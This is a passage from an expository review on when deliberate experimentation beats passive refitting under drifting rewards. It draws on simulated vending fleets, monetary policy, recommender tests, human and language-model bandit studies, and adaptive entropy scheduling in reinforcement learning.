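A test is worth its cost only if it improves on what passive refitting would achieve. Parikh and colleagues compare the two for an operator that knows what every order earns at each type of store but not the current mix of types. If every mix that fits the operator's data leads to the same orders, a test can't improve them and its cost is wasted. Parikh and colleagues identify two cases in which a test can add value.

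In the first case, the drift has ended, but the on-policy data don't determine the new best action. In the earlier example with three types of store, the passive operator stayed with small orders and lost 3.6 per store. A test of large orders would supply a second average, and the two averages determine the mix of store types. In the simulation, the test costs only 0.4 per large order. If the operator has 100 stores and 200 days left, correcting the mistake is worth up to 72,000.

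In the second case, the drift continues and the passive operator adapts too slowly. Suppose the share of busy stores in the two-type example starts at 25 percent and rises by one percentage point a week. Large orders become better when the share reaches 37.5 percent, after 12.5 weeks. A passive operator that gives all past weeks equal weight estimates the average share so far, which doesn't reach 37.5 percent until week 25. During this 12.5-week delay, with one order a day, it loses about 88 per store. A test can bring the switch forward, but the guaranteed gain is roughly proportional to the delay it avoids, minus a fixed amount per store, so the test has to save enough time.

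In both cases, the gain grows with the number of stores that share the same mix, including those that never take part in the test.

### A simulated fleet of vending machines

Parikh and colleagues tested these strategies on a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. Each machine holds up to three units and faces low, medium or high demand, averaging about 0.6, 1.8 or 3.6 units a day. Every day, the operator chooses one of six orders for each machine.

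The simulated worlds differ in four ways:

- **Cost of a mistake.** Mistakes are cheap if unsold units stay saleable for four more days. They are expensive if the units last only one more day and cost more to buy and throw away.
- **Breadth.** A narrow shift in demand affects two of the fleet's nine zones. In a broad one, demand also rises in the other seven.
- **Visibility.** In the two zones, demand can rise above what the machines stock, which the sales data hide, or it can fall, which they show. Five settings range from only a rise to only a fall.
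- **Speed.** Every day, each affected machine has a fixed chance of drawing a new demand level from the new mix. The chance ranges from 0.3 to 30 percent, so half of the shift takes anywhere from about 230 days to two days.

This gives 100 worlds, plus others in which nothing changes. Speed here means how quickly a single shift happens, whereas in the crossover model described earlier it meant how often the world switches back and forth. Because there is only one shift, the results of a test stay useful once the shift is over.

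The passive operator refits its estimate of the demand mix every day. The experimenting operator uses the same model, but every 28 days it also considers running tests. The researchers compare both operators, and two that explore continually, with a policy that never updates.

When mistakes are cheap, no strategy beats the fixed policy by more than 1 percent after a narrow shift or 4 percent after a broad one, because the fixed policy already stocks close to the machines' capacity. The strategies differ much more when mistakes are expensive. The table shows profit relative to the fixed policy. The figures for hidden shifts are medians over the five speeds, and those for no change come from one of the unchanged worlds.

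| Strategy | Narrow hidden shift | Broad hidden shift | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive refitting | +16% | +51% | +1% |
| Planned experiments | +11% | +72% | −1% |
| Thompson sampling | −42% | +50% | −95% |
| UCB | −5% | +35% | −26% |

After a narrow shift, passive refitting does best at every speed except the slowest. The sales data don't fully determine the new mix of demand, but every mix that fits them leads to the same orders, so tests only add cost. Two of the operator's first three tests also take place in zones the shift didn't reach.

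Planned experiments do best overall after a broad shift. In the 25 worlds with a broad shift and expensive mistakes, one of two versions of the planned experiment earns the most in 16, and Thompson sampling does in 8. Thompson sampling does best mainly when the shift is slow, including at the two slowest speeds when the change is fully hidden. Thompson sampling probably does so much better here than in an unchanged fleet because a large order usually sells once demand has risen almost everywhere.

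Experiments beat passive refitting by a wide margin at fewer speeds of change than the medians suggest. When the shift is hidden, their lead is 21 percentage points if machines have a 3 percent daily chance of a new draw, and 10 points if the chance is 1 percent. At the other three speeds, it is at most 5 points. The fastest shifts are over within days, so even a plain average of all past data is soon based mostly on data from after the shift. As more of the change becomes visible, the large leads occur at somewhat faster shifts.

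When nothing has changed and mistakes are expensive, experiments cost about 2 percent of the fixed policy's profit compared with passive refitting, close to their simulated cost of 1.4 to 1.8 percent. At the slowest speed, they cost nothing. UCB earns 16 to 30 percent less than the fixed policy, and Thompson sampling earns 87 to 96 percent less.

Exploration can also bankrupt an operator before it benefits from what it learns. In a separate test with 27 machines, each operator started with 30 days' profit and paid a daily fee equal to 90 percent of the fixed policy's average profit. It went bankrupt if its balance stayed negative for ten days in a row. In the worlds with narrow shifts and expensive mistakes, UCB went bankrupt in 86 percent of runs, Thompson sampling in 41 percent, the experimenting operator in 12 percent, and the passive operator in 7 percent. With broad shifts, every strategy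 went bankrupt in 20 to 26 percent of runs.

### Where the experiments' lead comes from

Although these shifts are hidden, the passive operator could usually find the right orders eventually. Parikh and colleagues checked the most extreme mix of demand in the broad, expensive worlds. The sales data don't fully determine this mix, but the operator's best guess from them leads to the same orders as the true mix at every possible stock level. The experiments therefore mainly help the operator find the right orders sooner, as in the second of the two cases above.

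A passive operator could also learn faster by discounting old data. In these simulations it never does, while the experimenting operator counts each test result as eight ordinary observations. Part of the experiments' advantage may therefore come from giving new data more weight. No strategy in the study combines passive refitting of the demand mix with discounting old data, so we can't tell how large that part is.

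The comparison with continual exploration isn't entirely fair either. UCB and Thompson sampling estimate the result of each order separately, while the experimenting operator knows what every order earns at each level of demand and only has to learn the mix. UCB and Thompson sampling also each use one setting in all the worlds. The researchers tuned UCB in the worlds where shifts are narrow and mistakes lose little, but tuned the experiments on nine of the 25 worlds in each group. A better-tuned exploration method that used the operator's knowledge might lose much less than 26 or 95 percent in an unchanged fleet.

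The experiment's lead over passive refitting also shrinks in small fleets. The main results use expected sales instead of random ones, an approximation accurate to within about 2 percentage points for 999 machines. With 27 machines and random sales, an earlier version of the experiment beat passive refitting by only 0.8 to 4.5 percent. Random variation in sales sometimes moved the passive operator off a bad policy, just as noise can free a Kalman filter stuck near an uninformative estimate.

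Planned experiments lose their advantage over passive refitting as demand reverses more often. In a fleet of 27 machines with expected sales, the advantage was 25 percentage points after a single hidden shift. It fell to 9 points when demand reversed every 512 days and to 2 points when it reversed every 256 days. With reversals every 128 days, there was no advantage. The operator pays for a test once, but earns less from the result when the next reversal comes sooner.

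After a broad hidden shift, tests that the operator picked at random from the list did as well as those the simulator ranked highest. In the unchanged fleet of 999 machines, though, using the simulator to reject tests that weren't worth running cut the total simulated cost from 2.5–3.3 percent of profit to 1.4–1.8 percent.

### Experimenting with monetary policy

Central banks have an especially strong reason to avoid experiments that could harm the economy. In *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation in the Days of Samuelson*, Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005) estimate how much a central bank would gain from deliberate experiments. Their policymaker is unsure which of two models of the economy is right. In one, which they associate with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, planned inflation lowers unemployment. In the other, which they associate with Robert Lucas, only unexpected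 inflation does, so planned inflation only does harm. The two models fit US data from 1948 to 1963 about equally well.

The researchers compare two policymakers who both update their beliefs by Bayes' rule every quarter. The forward-looking one considers how each choice will affect what it learns. The passive one sets policy as if its current beliefs would never change. Experimenting improved the expected outcome by well under 1 percent. It also cut the median time to identify the right model by about two years, or 10 percent, on average across the starting points they tried.

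If the trade-off was real, the median time starting from even odds and normal unemployment was 39 quarters with experiments and 45 without. If it wasn't, the times were 87 and 93 quarters. In the published version, Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2007) explain that random shocks to the economy are large enough to provide plenty of unintentional experiments. The passive policymaker also varies inflation in response to unemployment and learns from what follows.

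Learning is much slower for a policymaker who is almost certain that planned inflation has no effect. Such a policymaker keeps planned inflation close to zero and so has to learn from shocks alone. If the trade-off is real, the median time to find out is 267 quarters for the passive policymaker and 247 for the forward-looking one, more than 60 years in both cases.

The gain from experimenting also depends on how much the policymaker dislikes inflation. When Cogley and colleagues increased the weight on inflation tenfold, the passive policymaker varied inflation less and so learned less by accident, which made deliberate experiments more valuable. With a weight 160 times the original, the gain almost disappeared because neither policymaker was willing to vary inflation much. So a stronger aversion to acting can first raise the value of an experiment and then lower it.

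These figures are for an economy whose true model never changes. If the true model switched every ten years, both policymakers would often still be unsure which model applied when the next switch came. *Learning and Control* (Wieland, 1999) finds that the optimal policy includes some experimentation when parameters change over time. Beck and Wieland (2001) find the same for a central bank unsure about a possibly changing trade-off between output and inflation. But these findings don't show that experimentation is worth much, because some was also optimal in the fixed economy of Cogley and colleagues, where it was worth very little.

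Real policymakers also have a practical reason for caution. Cogley and colleagues point out that optimal experiments are hard to design, and that many badly designed ones would do worse than not experimenting. The policymaker in their paper has the easier task of choosing between two models whose coefficients it knows exactly.

### Live tests on recommender systems

Video platforms face constant hidden drift because new videos keep arriving with no data on how much people will like them. A recommender that shows only videos users are predicted to enjoy may never collect that data. But *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains that standard tests of exploration tend to show no benefit, or even a loss, because showing people videos whose appeal is less certain often reduces their engagement at first, and the benefits take a long time to appear.

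The usual test also misses some of those benefits. It randomly assigns users to a version with or without exploration, but both groups choose from the same videos. If exploration helps a new video find an audience, the recommender can then show it to the group without exploration too.

To prevent this, Su and colleagues split both the users and the videos on a large short-video platform. For example, one group of 5 percent of users might see only 5 percent of the videos, and a second group of the same size might see only a different 5 percent. The proportions have to match because a small group of users exploring the whole collection would hardly change it. In one half of the test, the recommender reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it had to compete normally.

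The researchers then counted how many videos did well without help. In the half with exploration, 58 percent more videos got over 1,000 further positive reactions within a week. Within three months, 48 percent more got over 10,000 and 54 percent more got over 10 million. The gap in early successes also widened over time, because creators in that half produced more videos that found an audience.

Su and colleagues ran a second test to find out whether users benefit from having more such videos. For four weeks, they hid a random share of the collection from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. The loss was roughly proportional to the drop in the number of videos that found an audience. Together, the two tests suggest that exploration benefits users in the long run, but the evidence is indirect. Losing existing videos may hurt users more than gaining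 new ones helps them, and the researchers note that the benefit of a larger collection could level off.

They also tested exploration directly for six weeks. A form of Thompson sampling ranked videos for 0.3 percent of traffic, while the ordinary system, which had no explicit exploration, ranked them for another 0.3 percent. The exploring version steadily increased the number of satisfied daily users. Positive reactions to new videos rose by 1 to 3 percent, depending on the videos' age, and users reacted positively to 1.25 percent more topics.

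Better information probably explains little of this gain. By the researchers' own reasoning, such a small share of traffic can't reveal much about the whole collection. They suggest that users found new interests and that people on this part of the platform prefer fresh videos. If so, part of the gain came from new videos being the better choice for immediate reward, and a passive learner with more accurate estimates would have chosen them too.

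*PIE* (2023) describes a live test designed to separate the effect of showing users exploratory content from the effect of learning from their reactions. One group saw exploratory content, and the recommender learned from their reactions. A second group saw it, but the recommender didn't use the results. A third group saw none, but their recommender learned from exploration. A fourth had no exploration at all. Exploration increased the number of strong connections between users and creators overall. Showing the content raised that number by 0.55 percent even when the recommender learned nothing from the results.

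## Do people and AI agents explore enough when rewards change?

In the live tests on recommender systems, engineers set the amount of exploration, but people and AI agents often have to decide for themselves when to try something else. Psychologists study these decisions with restless bandits, like the radio channels described earlier.

### People at drifting slot machines

In *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006) had 14 people choose repeatedly among four slot machines for points worth money. The machines' average payoffs drifted randomly and independently, so people could find out what a machine currently paid only by playing it. Afterward, 11 of the 14 said they had sometimes tried different machines to find out which paid most.

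The researchers used a Kalman filter to estimate what each player believed about each machine. In about 36 percent of roughly 4,160 choices, the player did not choose the machine with the highest estimate. Some of these may have been greedy choices that were misclassified because the filter's estimates were wrong, but probably not all.

Playing a machine that looks worse isn't always deliberate exploration, because people may simply choose inconsistently. Daw and colleagues therefore compared three rules:

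- **Occasional random choice.** The player usually picks the machine with the highest estimate and sometimes picks at random.
- **Softmax.** The player picks each machine with a probability proportional to e^(βm), where m is its estimated payoff and β is a constant.
- **Softmax with an uncertainty bonus.** The player first adds to each estimate an amount that grows with their uncertainty about that machine.

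Suppose a player estimates one machine at 60 points and another at 50, and β is 0.1. Under plain softmax, the player picks the worse-looking machine 27 percent of the time, whether they last tried it two rounds ago or a hundred. With a bonus, they become more likely to pick it the longer they leave it alone.

Plain softmax described the choices best. When Daw and colleagues fitted the third rule, the bonus came out close to zero. These players did try machines that looked worse, but they showed no sign of favoring the ones they knew least about.

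The test may have missed an uncertainty bonus, though. The players seem to have acted as if payoffs changed much faster than they did, so they counted little except the latest result. Someone who believes payoffs change that fast is about equally unsure of every machine they haven't just played, so the bonus hardly favors one of those machines over another.

Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis (2015) reached a different conclusion in *Uncertainty and Exploration in a Restless Bandit Problem*. According to Speekenbrink Lab's *Decisions in an uncertain and changing world*, uncertainty guided people's exploration, and a fairly simple rule accounted for their choices. The player imagines a plausible next reward for each option and picks the option with the highest one, much as in Thompson sampling. In the earlier example with products A and B, estimated at 12 and 8, a shop using this rule would display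 B about 16 percent of the time after one week without it and about 35 percent after a hundred. Plain softmax would give B the same share both times.

Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis also found that people explore more when the environment changes rapidly. Their rule predicts this, because faster change makes the player less sure of options they haven't tried lately. But more exploration isn't necessarily better, since when the environment changes fast enough, testing an option loses more reward than it gains.

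Later work leans toward some directed exploration but doesn't settle the question. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* compared eight models of play on a four-armed bandit. Models with a Kalman filter, which tracks uncertainty, consistently beat those with a simpler learning rule. *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration in Two-Step Sequential Decision Task* found a positive uncertainty bonus in a more complicated task and cites several restless-bandit studies that also found one, but in some of its data, adding the bonus didn't clearly improve the model.

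Habit complicates these estimates. Someone who tends to repeat their last choice keeps picking the option they know best, which looks like a dislike of uncertainty. If the model has no separate term for habit, this apparent dislike can cancel out a real bonus for uncertain options in the estimate.

*Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More* reports evidence that people both avoid uncertain options and seek them out. Its bandit task has three blue arms and three red ones. On each trial, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all the blue arms change together and a 1 in 4 chance that all the red ones do. A player who notices a change in one red arm can therefore infer that the other two have changed as well, so some apparent exploration in this task could be passive inference from this shared structure.

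### Paying to look

In an ordinary bandit task, every choice both earns a reward and provides information, so it is hard to tell which of the two motivated the choice. Navarro and Newell (2014), in *Information versus reward in a changing world*, used a task that separates them. On each trial, a machine turns on a blue or a red light. The player can either watch the light, which earns nothing, or bet on a color without seeing the result. A correct bet earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, but players learn their score only at the end of the game.

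A passive learner would watch at most once. After that, a bet on the color it saw has a positive expected payoff, while watching pays nothing, so it would bet on that color for the rest of the game.

The 108 participants, recruited online, each played five games of 50 trials. Every machine favored one color by 70 to 30. The favored color never changed for one group. The researchers told the other group that it might occasionally switch, and it switched once in four of the five games.

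Both groups watched most at the start of each game and occasionally after that. The group with changing machines watched less than the other group in the first ten trials but more in the remaining forty, so the possibility of change affected when people explored as well as how much.

The two groups' different experiences could have produced this pattern without any difference in strategy. But in each version of the experiment, both groups saw exactly the same lights in one game. They behaved alike when that was the first game but differently when it was the third or fifth, which suggests that they had learned from earlier games how often to check. A warning about change had no visible effect by itself.

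Navarro and Newell then fitted a Bayesian model in which the player bets only when confident enough. The player's confidence fades between observations because the favored color may have switched.

| | Unchanging machines | Changing machines |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of a switch per trial | 0% | 1.6% |
| Chance that people acted on | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Confidence people needed to bet | 71% | 63% |

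People acted as if change were much more common than it was. The model's fit is only moderately strong evidence, as Navarro and Newell acknowledge, because the model has ten adjustable parameters for 25 blocks of data per person. *Learning and choosing in an uncertain world* (Navarro, Newell and Schulze, 2016) develops a simpler account of this kind of task, in which evidence builds up across trials. People may therefore check at sensible times without calculating what a check is worth.

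Overestimating change can be a reasonable mistake, because failing to check for a change can lose more points than checking unnecessarily. In one sample game with no switch, a simulated player who assumed no change scored 29, while one who assumed a 5 percent chance of change per trial scored 21. When the favored color did switch, the first player scored −11 and the second scored 15.

These are single games, but the payoffs support the same conclusion. A player who is betting on the right color gives up an average of 0.4 points by watching for one trial. After a switch, each bet on the old color earns 0.8 points less than a bet on the new one. A check is therefore worthwhile if it leads the player to change colors more than half a trial sooner on average. If switches were rare enough, checking would not save that much time.

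The lower confidence threshold also makes sense when the favored color can change, because information about it goes out of date and a player who waits to be certain has less time to use what they learned.

### Language models that commit early

Language models seem to explore less flexibly than people. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) tested models, people and standard algorithms on several bandit tasks, including a four-armed one with changing rewards. The models committed to certain arms early, as if the rewards were fixed, and adjusted only after seeing a lot of evidence of change. A UCB algorithm also favored certain arms early, while people adapted better.

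The same study found that three models had substantially lower regret when they wrote out their reasoning before choosing. But lower regret doesn't show that a model detects changes in arms it has stopped playing. In a drifting bandit, the model's current arm can also get worse, and the model can respond to that using rewards it has already observed. An experimenter could test for exploration by holding the current arm steady, improving an arm the model has stopped playing, and counting the rounds until the model tries that arm again.

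More recent studies suggest that many models would do badly on such a test, although the rewards in these studies don't change. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), each agent completed 30 separate runs of 50 rounds, delegating work to one of two peers in each round. In most runs, the agent settled on one peer within a few rounds and stayed with it to the end, quite often choosing the worse peer. The UCB algorithm used for comparison settled on the better peer and still tried the other one.

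*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found a similar pattern in two bandit tasks with fixed odds. Both arms gave rewards 25 percent of the time in the first task, while the arms in the second gave rewards 75 and 25 percent of the time. The models learned slowly, chose almost deterministically and seldom rechecked the arm they had stopped choosing.

The model loses little by being this rigid in these games. In the first, neither arm is a mistake. In the second, once the model has found the better arm, each recheck of the other gives up half a reward on average. The rigidity would be more serious if the odds changed. If the two arms in the second game swapped odds, the model's rewards would fall, and even a slow learner should eventually respond. But if only the neglected arm changed, improving from 25 to 95 percent, the model would keep earning rewards at the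 same rate and have no evidence of the improvement.

Raising a model's temperature to encourage exploration mostly changes how its behavior looks and leaves its underlying strategy in place, according to *Rigidity in LLM Bandits*. A higher temperature gives less likely words a better chance, but the added randomness may just produce answers in the wrong format.

Training has a larger effect, but not always the intended one. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on bandits, using either supervised fine-tuning to imitate an algorithm such as UCB or reinforcement learning that rewarded the models' own choices. Both methods improved the models' scores, and the gains from reinforcement learning carried over better to other kinds of bandit. But the improvement came largely from more sophisticated exploitation.

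In a fixed environment, that may be all a model needs. But low average regret on fixed bandits is a poor guide to how well the model will perform when rewards drift, because training may have rewarded it for abandoning arms too soon.

All these experiments predate the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may explore better, because reasoning already helped in 2025, but better general performance alone doesn't show that they do.

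### Passive training and passive behavior

The imitation method in *When Greedy Wins* shows that passive training needn't lead to passive behavior. A model that learns from recordings doesn't choose its data, but if the recordings show an algorithm testing uncertain arms, the model can learn to test them too. Conversely, an agent may try many different actions during reinforcement learning and then, once deployed, always take the one that looks best.

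Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*. They trained agents only to imitate an expert's recorded behavior, then let them act for themselves. The agents experimented to find out which variables affected which, and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Language models could also learn such strategies from a prompt with a few examples of experimentation, explanations and reasoning.

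So a learner can experiment later without having experimented during training. But the strategy it learns, experimenting first and then pursuing the goal, suits a world that stays the same after the experiment. A model that imitates ordinary UCB on fixed bandits would probably have a similar weakness, because UCB tests inferior arms less and less often. To learn to keep checking, a model would probably need examples in which an option improved after the demonstrator had abandoned it.

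### Raising randomness when drift rises

Many deep reinforcement learning systems build in exploration by rewarding the agent for its policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the available actions. A larger weight, λ, on entropy makes the policy more random. *Tracking Drift* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes Adaptive Entropy Scheduling (AES), which sets λ according to how fast the environment seems to be changing.

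Their analysis gives the loss in each round as roughly

C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ,

where ξ is how far the best policy has just moved and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If λ is too low, the agent is slow to follow the best policy. If it is too high, the agent acts too randomly. The best value is √(C₁ξ/C₂), so four times as much drift calls for twice the weight on entropy.

The agent can't observe ξ, so AES uses temporal-difference errors instead. These measure how far the agent's prediction of future reward is from the reward it gets plus its next prediction. AES takes the 90th percentile of the errors in the current training batch, smooths it, and sets

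λ = κ × √(average signal since training began),

where κ is a constant. It also keeps λ between fixed limits.

The main theorem is that if the signal is never smaller than the true drift, total regret is at most of order √(TA), where T is the number of rounds and A is the sum of the signals. If the average signal falls toward zero, so does this bound on average regret per round.

But the proof assumes that the learner sees the loss of every action in every round, including those it didn't take, so exploration provides no information. Randomness helps only because a policy that has put nearly all its weight on one action takes a long time to shift to another. The theorem is therefore about how quickly an agent can switch actions and doesn't address how it learns that it should.

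Wang and colleagues tested AES with four learning algorithms on 12 tasks, mostly simulated robots, with five runs of each. In one group of tasks, abrupt changes multiplied a robot's body mass by 0.7 to 1.3 and its joint friction by 0.5 to 1.5. The table shows how long agents took to recover from abrupt changes, as a share of all training steps, averaged over the 12 tasks. It also shows how much of their score agents lost to abrupt changes in the mass and friction tasks, compared with the same method in an unchanging environment.

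| Algorithm | Recovery time | Recovery time with AES | Score lost | Score lost with AES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 14.0% | 7.7% | 33% | 30% |
| PPO | 12.1% | 8.4% | 25% | 27% |
| SQL | 15.7% | 9.7% | 35% | 20% |
| MEow | 11.6% | 6.4% | 27% | 3% |

Every algorithm recovered faster with AES, but not all of the improvement is related to drift. On these robot tasks, AES raised SAC's score by 30 percent with abrupt changes and by 24 percent when nothing changed, so most of SAC's benefit may come from a better general level of randomness. MEow gained much more when the environment changed than when it didn't.

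The schedule also reacts slowly late in training because it averages the signal over the whole run. Suppose the signal has averaged 0.04 over a million updates, so that λ is 0.2 with κ at 1. If a change then quadruples the signal for 10,000 updates, λ rises only to about 0.203. A version that responded directly to the latest signal scored 0.76 overall, below both AES (0.84) and a fixed λ (0.78). Bursts of exploration after each change therefore probably don't explain the faster recovery.

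These scores also don't reflect the rewards that agents lost by acting randomly during training, because Wang and colleagues evaluated each agent with its randomness switched off. The standard algorithms already act randomly to some extent, so the experiment compares two amounts of exploration and doesn't include a passive learner.

A more basic limitation of AES is that it can't detect a change that affects only actions the policy no longer takes, because its signal comes from the agent's own experience, recent or stored. In Sutton's maze, a blocked route would produce large errors and raise λ, but a new shortcut would produce no errors, so AES would not increase exploration. The agent might still find the shortcut through whatever randomness remained in its policy.

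Wang and colleagues suggest calibrating the signal in simulations where the size of the drift is known, so that the signal exceeds the true drift with high probability. This works only if the real changes resemble the simulated ones. If the simulations included hidden changes, small prediction errors would no longer be evidence that little had changed, so the calibrated signal would have to stay high even when all the agent's predictions were correct. The agent would then explore heavily all the time.

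The published experiments don't test this case. Changes in mass, friction or gravity affect almost anything a robot does, and an agent whose goal has moved soon finds that the old location no longer gives a reward.
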